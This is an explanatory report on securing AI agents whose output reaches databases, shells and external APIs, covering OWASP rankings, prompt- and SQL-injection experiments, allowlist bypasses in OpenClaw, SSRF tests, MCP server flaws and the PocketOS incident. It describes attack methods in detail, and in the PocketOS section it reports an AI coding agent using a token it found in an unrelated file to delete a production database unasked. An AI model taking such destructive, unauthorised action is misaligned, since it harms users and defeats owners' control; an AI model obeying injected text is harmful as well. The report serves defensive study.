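# Letting AI Output Act on Databases, Shells and External APIs: Safeguards and Human Review

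## How model output reaches databases, shells and outside services

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a database or move money on its own, but companies increasingly wrap models in ordinary software that acts on the model's output. The software may run the text as a database query, pass it to a shell (the command line for giving instructions to an operating system) or turn it into a request to another company's service. Developers usually call the combination an agent when the model also chooses the next action.

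An error in a model's output can mislead a reader, but if software acts on that output, the error can also delete records or send money to a stranger. An attacker can cause the same harm by inserting text into the material the model works from. The safeguards therefore mostly apply between the output and its effect. They check the output, limit what it can reach, provide ways to undo its effects, and require people to approve the riskier actions.

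### One refund, from email to payment

An online shop might use an agent to handle its support inbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders in a database and issues refunds through a payments API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her $38 back.

The shop's software first builds a prompt, the full text the model will work from. The prompt combines the shop's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the body of the email. To get the order details, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments, here `lookup_order` with the number 4417. The tool call is only text and does nothing by itself. A parser, a small piece of conventional code, picks out the function name and the argument, and the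 software runs the matching database query. The software then adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

This time the model writes `issue_refund` with order 4417 and the amount 38.00. The parser reads the call, the software sends a request to the payments API with the shop's secret key, and the money leaves the account. In the last round, the model drafts a reply and the software emails it to the customer.

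Security engineers describe such a path as running from a source to a sensitive sink, terms that predate language models. A source is a point where data enters a program, and it is untrusted if an outsider can influence it. The email is an obvious example. The database can be an untrusted source too if the shop stores the delivery note that a customer typed at checkout, because the lookup then carries the customer's words back into the prompt. A sink is a point where data takes effect, such as a database write, a command execution or a call to an external API. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, extends the term to a person who reads the output and believes it.

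Taint is a mark on data showing that some or all of it came from an untrusted source. A customer's email is tainted, and so is any prompt that contains it. The cautious approach is to treat everything the model writes afterwards as tainted too, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output.

A gate is any check that sits between model output and a sink and can allow, change, delay or block the action. The refund path could include several gates.

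| Point on the path | Role | What a gate could check |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the prompt | Untrusted source | Nothing yet, as the model has produced no output |
| The parser reads a tool call | Neither source nor sink | Whether the function exists and its arguments have the right form |
| The software queries the orders database | Sink; the result is also a source | Whether the order belongs to the customer who wrote |
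| The software calls the payments API | Sink | Whether the amount fits the order and stays under a limit |
| The software mails the reply | Sink | Whether the message goes only to that customer and holds no one else's data |

An agent's permissions determine how much damage these gates have to prevent. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that looks up orders needs permission to read the orders table but not to delete from it. The blast radius of an action is everything it could damage if it is wrong. If the payments key allows at most $50 per refund, one bad refund costs at most $50. With an uncapped key, it could cost whatever the shop has taken in. A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, so a hundred bad ones could still cost $5,000.

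### Why the shop cannot trust its own model's output

Anyone who influences a model's input can influence its output, and the customer writes part of the prompt. The shop therefore has reason to distrust the output, even though it picked the model, wrote its instructions and may even run it on its own machines.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of common software flaws, including a top ten for LLM applications. An entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, compares passing on model output to giving users indirect access to extra functions. It advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" by validating its responses before they reach backend code.

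Prompt injection is the deliberate version of this influence, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A direct injection comes from the attacker's own conversation with the model, for example through a chat box on the shop's website. An indirect injection sits in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 guide that closely resembles the support agent. An attacker plants text in a support ticket, and the model uses its own higher credentials to do something the attacker could not do directly, such as dumping a database. Similarly, the fraudulent customer doesn't need a payments key, only a way to get his text read by a system that holds one.

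No one can reliably filter such text out of the inbox. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, told ReversingLabs that this is because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately. Language models have no equivalent. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM list, said in the same article that the community first assumed, wrongly, that enough care would mostly prevent prompt injection. Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor, so he has something to gain from the gloomier view, but the single channel is a fact about how prompts work.

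Models can also make damaging mistakes without an attacker's involvement. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists hallucination, the production of confident falsehoods, as a trigger of damaging actions alongside prompt injection. A harmless but badly written prompt can cause hallucination, as can a weak model. The support agent might read an email that mentions two orders and refund the wrong one, or refund 3800 instead of 38.00.

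*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post on the vendor Invicti's blog, describes a hypothetical case in which an assistant reports a vulnerability that does not exist and files an urgent ticket, and an on-call engineer loses three hours to it. An assistant with write access to live systems could also change them to fix the nonexistent fault.

A filter that searches the shop's incoming mail for hostile instructions would miss the lost decimal point, because that error involves no hostile text. A check in front of the payments API that compares the amount with the order total stops both the error and the crude fraud, because it works regardless of why the amount is wrong.

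### Unchecked output and excessive agency

OWASP divides the weaknesses on this path into two easily confused categories. Improper Output Handling means the software does too little to validate or clean the model's text before another component uses it. Excessive Agency means the system has too much functionality, permission or autonomy, so bad output can do damage regardless of why it was bad.

The refund agent can fail in the first way if the shop's software builds its database query by pasting the model's order number into a line of SQL, the language of database queries. A customer gives the order number as "4417" followed by a fragment of SQL, and the model copies the whole string into its `lookup_order` call. The database can't distinguish the fragment from the number, so it runs both and returns every customer's orders, which are now in the prompt and may end up in the reply. The agent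 needed the lookup tool and read access to the orders table, but the software didn't check that the order number consisted only of digits.

The second kind of failure can happen when an agent is supposed to refund only damaged goods worth less than $50, but the shop has given it a key that can refund any order in full. Suppose a customer sends an email that imitates an internal notice and says order 9020 qualifies for a full refund. The order is for a $4,000 laptop that the customer has received and means to keep. The model writes a call to `issue_refund` with order 9020 and the amount 4000.00. The function exists, the order is real and belongs to the sender, and the amount matches, so the call passes a check of its form and the software issues the refund.

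All three of OWASP's root causes can contribute to that loss, and each has its own remedy:

- Excessive functionality: the tool offers more than the task needs. OWASP gives the case of a mailbox plugin, meant for summarising messages, that can also send them. The shop could offer a tool that refunds only items reported as damaged.
- Excessive permissions: the identity behind the tool can do too much. A tool that only reads data may log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete it. The shop could cap the payments key.
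- Excessive autonomy: a high-impact action goes through with no independent check. The shop could hold any refund over $50 until an employee confirms it.

In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, Constantin (2026) reports that Wilson recommends similar safeguards: read-only tools, requests that stay within the user's own identity, a policy check between the model and all downstream systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

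The two categories overlap more in their remedies than in their definitions. Checking the output's form perfectly would prevent the leaked orders but not the laptop refund. Tight permissions help in both cases, because a smuggled query can reach only what the database account can reach. OWASP lists privileges beyond those of ordinary users as a condition that makes unchecked output more harmful. If the shop could make only one improvement this month, cutting permissions would probably be the better choice, though the query would still be vulnerable.

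OWASP's 2026 guide also has a diagram that, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), arranges risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, such as prompt injection. The middle ring holds weaknesses that transmit and amplify an attack, including Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. The centre holds the final harms, such as leaked data. In the shop's case, the deceptive email is the entry point, the pasted query or the uncapped key is the amplifier, and the loss is the final harm. The order is not strict. Eric points out that dashed outlines mark risks that belong to more than one ring, such as a compromised tool, which can be where an attack begins.

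### How OWASP ranks the two flaws

OWASP (2026) released the new edition of its top ten in August 2026. Excessive Agency climbed from sixth place to third, and Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to tenth.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
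| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

In Invicti's article, Excessive Agency rises three places on the list, while Unbounded Consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources and money, rises four, from tenth to sixth. Invicti nonetheless calls the rise of Excessive Agency the biggest on the list.

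Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, as ReversingLabs reports, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort. The ranking gave 75% of the weight to the practitioners' vote and 25% to the incident data. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment, but the data still had enough weight to move an entry where the two differed sharply.

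Both the votes and the incident records pointed to a higher rank for Excessive Agency, which makes its rise one of the better-supported moves on the list. NTTデータ先端技術 notes in its column that little was added to the entry's text, and interprets the rise as a sign that an already known danger has now surfaced in practice. That fits the account of Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, who told ReversingLabs that agents with memory, tools and file access had become the norm by 2026.

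Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagreed with the ranking in the same ReversingLabs article. He argued that a system needs plenty of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent generates afresh on every run. The second point is a fair objection to reviewing an agent once and then trusting it, but a weaker objection to relying on permissions. A $50 cap on the payments key works even if nobody can predict what the agent will do. Self-repair may prevent further false refunds, but it does not recover money already paid out.

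Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to prevent injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because poor record-keeping would also leave few entries. For example, a shop that loses $4,000 to a deceptive email has little reason to report it to a public vulnerability database.

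The list also doesn't cover much of what a support agent does. OWASP's project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say it covers only models that serve as a component inside an application. For models that call tools, keep memory between sessions and set off consequences downstream, they refer readers to a separate list, the OWASP Agentic Top 10. The refund agent calls tools and moves money, so its owner needs both lists.

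Improper Output Handling fell to last place as the five entries below it in 2025 moved above it. Because the ranking is relative, this could happen without any application becoming safer. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributed the drop to greater urgency elsewhere on the list. The category has also expanded to include terminals that obey control codes hidden in model output, and programs that automatically fetch any link in the output, which attackers can use to steal data.

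A risk's place in the ranking also doesn't measure how bad one failure can be in a particular system. One of the scenarios OWASP published under this heading in 2025 involves a chat feature that turns users' requests into database queries. A user asks it to delete all the tables, nothing checks the query the model writes, and the database runs it.

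## Injection at the sink: SQL, commands and outgoing requests

A user who gets a chat feature to delete its database tables is exploiting injection, a weakness much older than language models. Injection happens when a program builds an instruction partly from an outsider's text, and the interpreter that receives it treats that text as part of the instruction. An interpreter here means any software that reads text and acts on it, such as a database engine that runs SQL, a shell that runs commands, or an HTTP client that sends web requests to a URL.

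*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight kinds of web flaw in applications built around models. It concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence from ordinary language into a component that trusts what it receives, rather than creating the flaw itself. The classic defences therefore still work at many sinks. But most of them assume that a programmer wrote the instruction in advance and left gaps for outside data, so they are much less effective when the model writes the whole instruction.

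### Databases

A database engine parses SQL before running it, which means it sorts the text into keywords, names and values. The SQL fragment smuggled in with order 4417 worked because the shop's software pasted it into the query before this step. Parameter binding, the mechanism behind the parameterized query, reverses the order of events. The programmer writes the statement with placeholders:

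```sql
SELECT item, total
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?;
```

The engine parses this text before the software supplies the values for the question marks. The model provides the first value, which the engine only compares with order numbers. An injected fragment of SQL matches no order, so the query returns nothing or an error. The software takes the second value from the customer's account record, so the model cannot choose whose orders the query returns.

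Many companies want more flexibility than this. A customer may ask which of her March orders are still on the way, and nobody wrote a query for that, so the software lets the model write one:

```sql
SELECT order_id, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 812 AND status = 'in transit';
```

After reading a manipulative email, the same model might write this instead:

```sql
SELECT customer_name, address
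FROM orders;
```

Both statements are valid SQL, so the engine runs them. Binding can't help, because a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table, a column or the verb at the start. The damage in the last statement comes from the columns it names and the condition it leaves out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call prepared statements (queries with bound parameters) necessary for values but not enough when the model generates the query's structure. For that case they recommend read-only database accounts, a list of permitted tables and columns, and a parser that rejects destructive operations.

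In the standard experiment on this problem, described in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a small job-listings site with a chatbot on LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain prompted the model for a query, ran it on the database, and returned the result to the model to write an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard.

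The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5. They tested a "chain" design, which runs one query per question, and an "agent" design, which runs as many as the model generates. They then tried four defences on a separate bookstore application.

| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Restricted database account |
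| Change a user's record | 100% | 100% | Restricted database account |
| Read out the whole users table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | 100% | 100% | Restricted database account |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Falsify other users' answers through planted text | 100% | 60% | Second model as guard |
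| Change a victim's email address through planted text | Not applicable | 100% | Restricted database account; second model as guard |

With LangChain's default prompt, the attacker needed only to ask, in SQL or in English. Adding rules to the prompt helped a little. When researchers told the model to refuse everything except read queries, a direct request to ignore the rule failed, but the attack succeeded once they added a fake record showing that the forbidden command had already worked. A user could get around the privacy rule by claiming to be someone else.

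In the last two attacks, the attacker put text in a job advertisement instead of messaging the chatbot, and the chatbot read it when another user asked about vacancies. In the most elaborate version, the chatbot changed that user's email address to the attacker's and then answered the question without mentioning any of this. That would let the attacker take over the account.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models, two of which were too unreliable to run the agent. Every attack worked on all five capable models, counting the original, except the one that changed an email address. GPT-4 resisted that attack. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 made the change but either revealed it in the answer or got stuck in a loop.

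Query rewriting is the most instructive of the four defences, because it restores the boundary that binding loses. If the model writes `SELECT email FROM users`, a conventional parser replaces the table with a subquery that holds only the current user's rows:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS own_rows;
```

After the SQL is rewritten, the model can still query for every email address, but the query returns only one. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. Preloading puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model does not need to query the sensitive table. The guard was another model that checked query results for planted instructions. It added about 0.4 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could inject instructions into the guard as well.

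The success rates are out of date. In tests in April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not reproduce similar techniques on newer models, although they didn't try hard to develop better ones. The point about SQL still holds, because a database runs any valid statement that its account permits.

### Shell commands and generated code

A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, sends one program's output to the next, and expands wildcards into lists of file names. Suppose the shop's agent prints return labels by pasting the customer's name into a command line. If the name contains a command separator, the shell runs the text after it as a second command, with all the permissions of the shop's software. An attacker could use this to read files, copy the payments key or install a program. Security engineers call this remote code execution when the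 attacker triggers it from another machine.

Programming languages offer similar ways to execute text. In Python, `eval` evaluates text as an expression, and `exec` runs it as a program. Both run the text inside the application, where it can reach the application's secrets. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, `exec` instead passes text to a shell. An application can also start a separate interpreter to run code.

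Some products exist to run the model's code. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application for mathematics in which the model turns a user's problem into code, and the application runs the code and returns the answer. An attacker only has to pose a "problem" whose solution encrypts the connected database or prints its contents. Validating the form of the output would do little to prevent this, because malicious code can be well formed.

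Other interpreters are easier to overlook. A developer who would never call `eval` on a model's reply might still use it as a template. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw, found by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, in which an application passed the model's reply to Jinja2, a tool for filling in page templates. Jinja2 evaluates any expression between double curly braces, and some expressions can access the operating system.

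The classic defence against command injection is to skip the shell and start the program directly, with its arguments in a list. A separator in the customer's name then stays part of the name. Like parameter binding, this protects only the arguments, not the choice of program. The program can also still read an argument as one of its own options. When the model writes the whole command, the software has to check whether it is acceptable, often against an allowlist of what may run.

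Researchers found such flaws early in the frameworks developers used to build these applications. LLMSmith, a tool by Tong Liu and colleagues, traced paths from a user's input through the model to functions that execute code, then tried to exploit them with prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives figures that appear to come from an early version of that work. It reports 13 flaws in six frameworks, including 12 that allowed remote code execution. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection, though this share isn't an estimate for applications in general. By the time Liu and colleagues published at a conference in 2024, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the count had reached 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. Eleven of the flaws received a CVE number, the public identifier for a software flaw.

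*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a later dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in systems built around models. The paper cites a 2025 advisory on remote code execution in vLLM, a program for running models, caused by a flaw in the parser for one model's tool calls. A parser is only supposed to read text, so developers could easily leave it off their list of sinks.

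### An approval that covered too much

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, can run shell commands on its owner's computer. In allowlist mode, it checks each command against stored rules, and the owner can add a rule by answering "allow always" to an approval request. CVE-2026-22175 was a mistake in what the software stored.

BusyBox and Toybox are programs that each pack many standard commands, including a shell, into a single file. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), OpenClaw did not recognise them as wrappers for other commands. When an owner permanently allowed a command that ran through one of them, OpenClaw saved the location of the wrapper instead of the command inside it. Any later command run through the same wrapper matched the rule and ran without new approval.

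*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how an outsider could get that far. The attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a tool call, and OpenClaw passes the call to `spawn()`, a function that starts programs. In the paper's example, the command reads the computer's password file. The advisory shows that the owner must also have already granted "allow always" to a command through such a wrapper. Starting programs without a shell doesn't help here, because the program being started contains one.

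The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.22-2. In the next release, the maintainers tied approvals to the inner command and made the software refuse when it can't identify that command with confidence. They rated the flaw moderate. NIST's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail* lists a score of 7.1 out of 10 (high) from the security company VulnCheck, which saw more potential for tampering than the maintainers did. Neither rating includes any loss of confidential data, which is hard to reconcile with the password file.

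This was one of many similar bugs. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and found that 77 concerned the component that decides which commands may run. They attribute this concentration to the assumption that software can tell what a command is from its text. Attackers can defeat this analysis by splitting a command across lines, abbreviating an option or changing an environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start).

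GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) records a clear example from February. OpenClaw treated a few text tools as safe if they received no file names. But it checked the command before the shell expanded wildcards and variables, so a command could pass the check and then run with file names in it. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-53848* (2026) recorded another bypass, through wrappers, in versions before 2026.5.26. Its severity was low, and only authenticated operators could exploit it.

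OpenClaw was an unusually visible target, so the number of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. But its maintainers were still fixing individual bypasses months after the first ones, which suggests that the approach is at fault as well as the code. A shop that needs return labels would do better to give its agent a `print_label` tool that accepts only an order number than a shell with a list of forbidden command patterns.

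### Outgoing requests

The refund agent's calls to the payments API are fairly safe from request injection, because a programmer fixed the address and the model supplies only an order number and an amount. The risk is greater if the agent also opens links. If a customer sends a link to a photo of the cracked kettle, for example, the shop's server fetches whatever is at that address.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker supplies an address that the server can reach but the attacker can't, and the server sends a request to it. The address might be that of an internal administration page or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can issue credentials to machines inside the network. Many internal services trust any request from inside the network. The attacker may learn which services exist, read their data or, if a service accepts changes through a simple web request, alter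 it.

An HTTP client splits a URL into protocol, host, port, path and query. It then looks up the host's numerical address, connects to it, and often follows redirects. A harmless-looking hostname can therefore lead to an internal machine, and a permitted page can redirect to a forbidden one. A gate that checks only the URL's text has the same weakness as OpenClaw's command filter. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build URLs itself from validated identifiers. It should also convert each URL to a standard form before checking it, and reject internal addresses and unsafe redirects.

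The researchers tested what happens without such checks. Their application, TicketOracle, had an assistant that answered questions about concerts, with a single tool that fetched any URL. An administration service on the same machine accepted only local requests. In April 2026, they tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each, by asking the assistant to fetch internal addresses.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never complied. In all ten attempts, the other five models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fetched an address that deleted or changed records. The page-fetching tool could delete users because the administration service accepted deletions through ordinary page requests. Llama 3.3 also complied in every attempt at the other three attacks, while GPT-oss refused most of them.

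The ten attempts behind these figures were not independent, because they took place in one conversation and the model could see its earlier answers. For most attacks, the researchers counted a success only if the assistant also repeated the result to the attacker. An attack that made the assistant delete a user would count as a failure if the assistant didn't report the deletion.

The researchers then added a list of permitted URLs to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on every model. They also planted a concert review that falsely said a URL had been added to the list. GPT-oss had obeyed a planted review in five of ten attempts without the list and obeyed none with it, but Llama 3.3 went from six to ten. The other five models resisted with and without the list. A model can misjudge a list in its prompt, but application code enforcing the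 same list would have rejected the planted address regardless of the model.

An outgoing request can also leak data. Everything after the question mark in a URL is sent to the receiving server, which normally logs it. If a planted instruction causes the refund agent to add a customer's home address to an image link, requesting the image sends the address outside the shop. Blocking internal destinations doesn't prevent this, because the recipient is an ordinary public website.

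A list of permitted destinations helps as long as the attacker can't read what arrives at any of them. If the shop has to accept photos from anywhere, its software can copy the link from the email unchanged instead of letting the model write it. The model then can't put the stolen address in the link, though the link still needs the checks against SSRF.

### The confused deputy

Request forgery is one form of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The administration service in TicketOracle received a request from a trusted machine and could not detect that an outsider had chosen the address. Similarly, the database in the job-listings experiment received a request from a chatbot account with permission to change email addresses.

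The failure can occur without any injected syntax. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case, published by Sumit Shah in November 2025, in which a shop's public chatbot looked up orders by number. The order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern. Shah asked for the contact details on orders that weren't his, and the chatbot gave him other customers' email and shipping addresses. He could request several orders at a time. The lookup did not check who was asking, and nothing limited the number of questions.

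Neither parameter binding nor a format check would have helped, because each order number was a genuine value in its proper place. The remedy is to search only the orders that belong to the person asking, as the first query above does with its condition on `customer_id`. The software has to supply that person's identity, because a model will often accept a claim made in conversation. For an agent that works from email, the sender's address is not sufficient proof, because senders can forge it. The shop might reply only to the address already on the order, so that a forger never sees the answer.

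The outsider's influence can also come long before the deputy's action. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario with an assistant that keeps a memory between sessions. A malicious web page makes the user's logged-in browser send a request that writes a false payment address into that memory. Weeks later, the user asks where to send a payment, and the assistant gives the attacker's address. The memory entry contains only a false fact, with no instruction for a filter to detect. Existing web protections against forged browser requests would block the write, so the developer has to treat the memory as a sink in its own right.

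### The same flaws in Model Context Protocol servers

Developers increasingly connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools any compatible agent can find and call. The protocol defines the format of the calls, but *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not enforce limits on privilege, so the safety of each tool depends on whoever wrote it.

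Snyk Labs, a security research group, documented an early example, CVE-2025-5277. The server aws-mcp-server ran commands for Amazon's cloud service and allowed a second command to follow the intended one. Such servers often run on a developer's own computer, where outsiders can't connect to them, but an attacker can reach one by hiding an instruction in a file that the developer's coding assistant reads. A routine request to list stored files then produces a tool call with the attacker's command attached.

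A tool's description may not show that the tool is dangerous. Sun and colleagues found a flaw in bytebot, an agent that operates a computer inside a container, an isolated environment. One of its tools appeared only to write a file to a chosen location, but its code inserted the location into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights. The researchers scanned 39,884 public MCP code repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws of this general kind, 67 of which had CVE numbers by publication. They confirmed each flaw by getting an agent to trigger it from a written prompt.

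Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 reported vulnerabilities from 45 servers. About half (27) were command injection, nine let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, three were SSRF and two were SQL injection.

But that figure is a share of known flaws, so it is a poor guide to how many servers have one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) looked for suspicious code patterns in 14,353 servers and found signs of command injection in 1.06%. Correcting for false positives lowered the estimate to 0.18%, or roughly 26 servers. Half of the servers in the registry the study sampled have at most one GitHub star, so many probably have few users.

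Servers on the open internet look worse. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that live tests of 414 of them in July 2026 found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and SSRF aimed at cloud metadata services. Of the servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may connect. The study also counted 687 tools that let callers run shell commands without access controls. Sun and colleagues exclude such tools from their count because running commands is their purpose. Servers can therefore be dangerous even when injection flaws are rare, because an attacker who can call an open shell doesn't need one.

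Repairs tend to be slow and are sometimes incomplete. Shi and colleagues found that a fix took 37.3 days on average and changed about 204 lines of code, and that four of 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. They describe CVE-2025-5276, an SSRF flaw in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. A contributor restricted the tool to web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the new check relied on another project and inherited its known bypasses.

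Because repairing code is laborious, Shi and colleagues propose putting security warnings in the tools' descriptions and having the model reconsider each call before making it. In tests with GPT-4o, the two measures together cut the success rate of attacks from 56.61% to 0.04%. Even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw reduced the rate to 9.89% without the model reconsidering its calls, compared with 21.63% for a general warning. The model may simply have become more reluctant to use the tools. The benchmark's 792 prompts were all malicious, so it didn't measure how many harmless calls the model would also refuse. The method helps people who can't change a server's code, but it leaves the flaw in place and relies on the model's judgment, as the list in TicketOracle's prompt did.

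## Destructive actions without an attacker

An agent can destroy data without any injected text, using a valid credential and a well-formed request. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. For example, if a damaged customer record blocked a refund, the support agent would overreach by deleting the record to clear the error. Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts of the incident.

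### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. Deleting the volume required an API token, a secret string that proves a caller's authority, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes.

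The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, calling `volumeDelete`. Railway's software accepted the token and took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live production database. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

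In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab confirms the request and says the API treated it like any other authenticated call. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. People could make the same mistake. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway forum thread, a customer reports deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, and an employee replies that `volumeDelete` is immediate and permanent.

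The two accounts disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that its process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than the work required. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens mainly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but a token created to manage production domains might still have been able to delete it.

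### What the press got wrong

The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup's Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent's task was to fix the credential mismatch, but Crane writes that the agent ran into the mismatch during another task. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment, while Crane places the task in staging. Crane's account is closer to the event, but his post doesn't include the original instruction or a session log. In all the accounts, nobody asked the agent to delete the production database.

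Reports also differ on whether PocketOS got its data back. Jacobs describes a permanent loss of the months of data since the old backup, and Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover that data. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss" in a summary labelled "AI generated".

These accounts match Crane's first post, but the data was soon restored. Crane told ABC News that Railway's chief executive got it back within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The chief executive confirmed this, and Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the data as restored "apparently in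 full".

Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane had no way to know that. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A Railway employee also wrote in the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that the company was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could no longer remove both.

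Other customers could not count on a similar rescue. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, cited the PocketOS case and asked for similar help, but was told that this kind of deletion didn't have the same safeguards.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats the reply as testimony, and several headlines called it a confession.

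The model generated this reply after the event, in answer to a question that invited an admission of fault. Other evidence supports parts of the reply, such as the deletion, but nothing else supports the claim about the guess. A model can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match the process that produced the command. The reply is also an unreliable guide to the rules. One rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that records versions of files, but the request to Railway was not a Git command.

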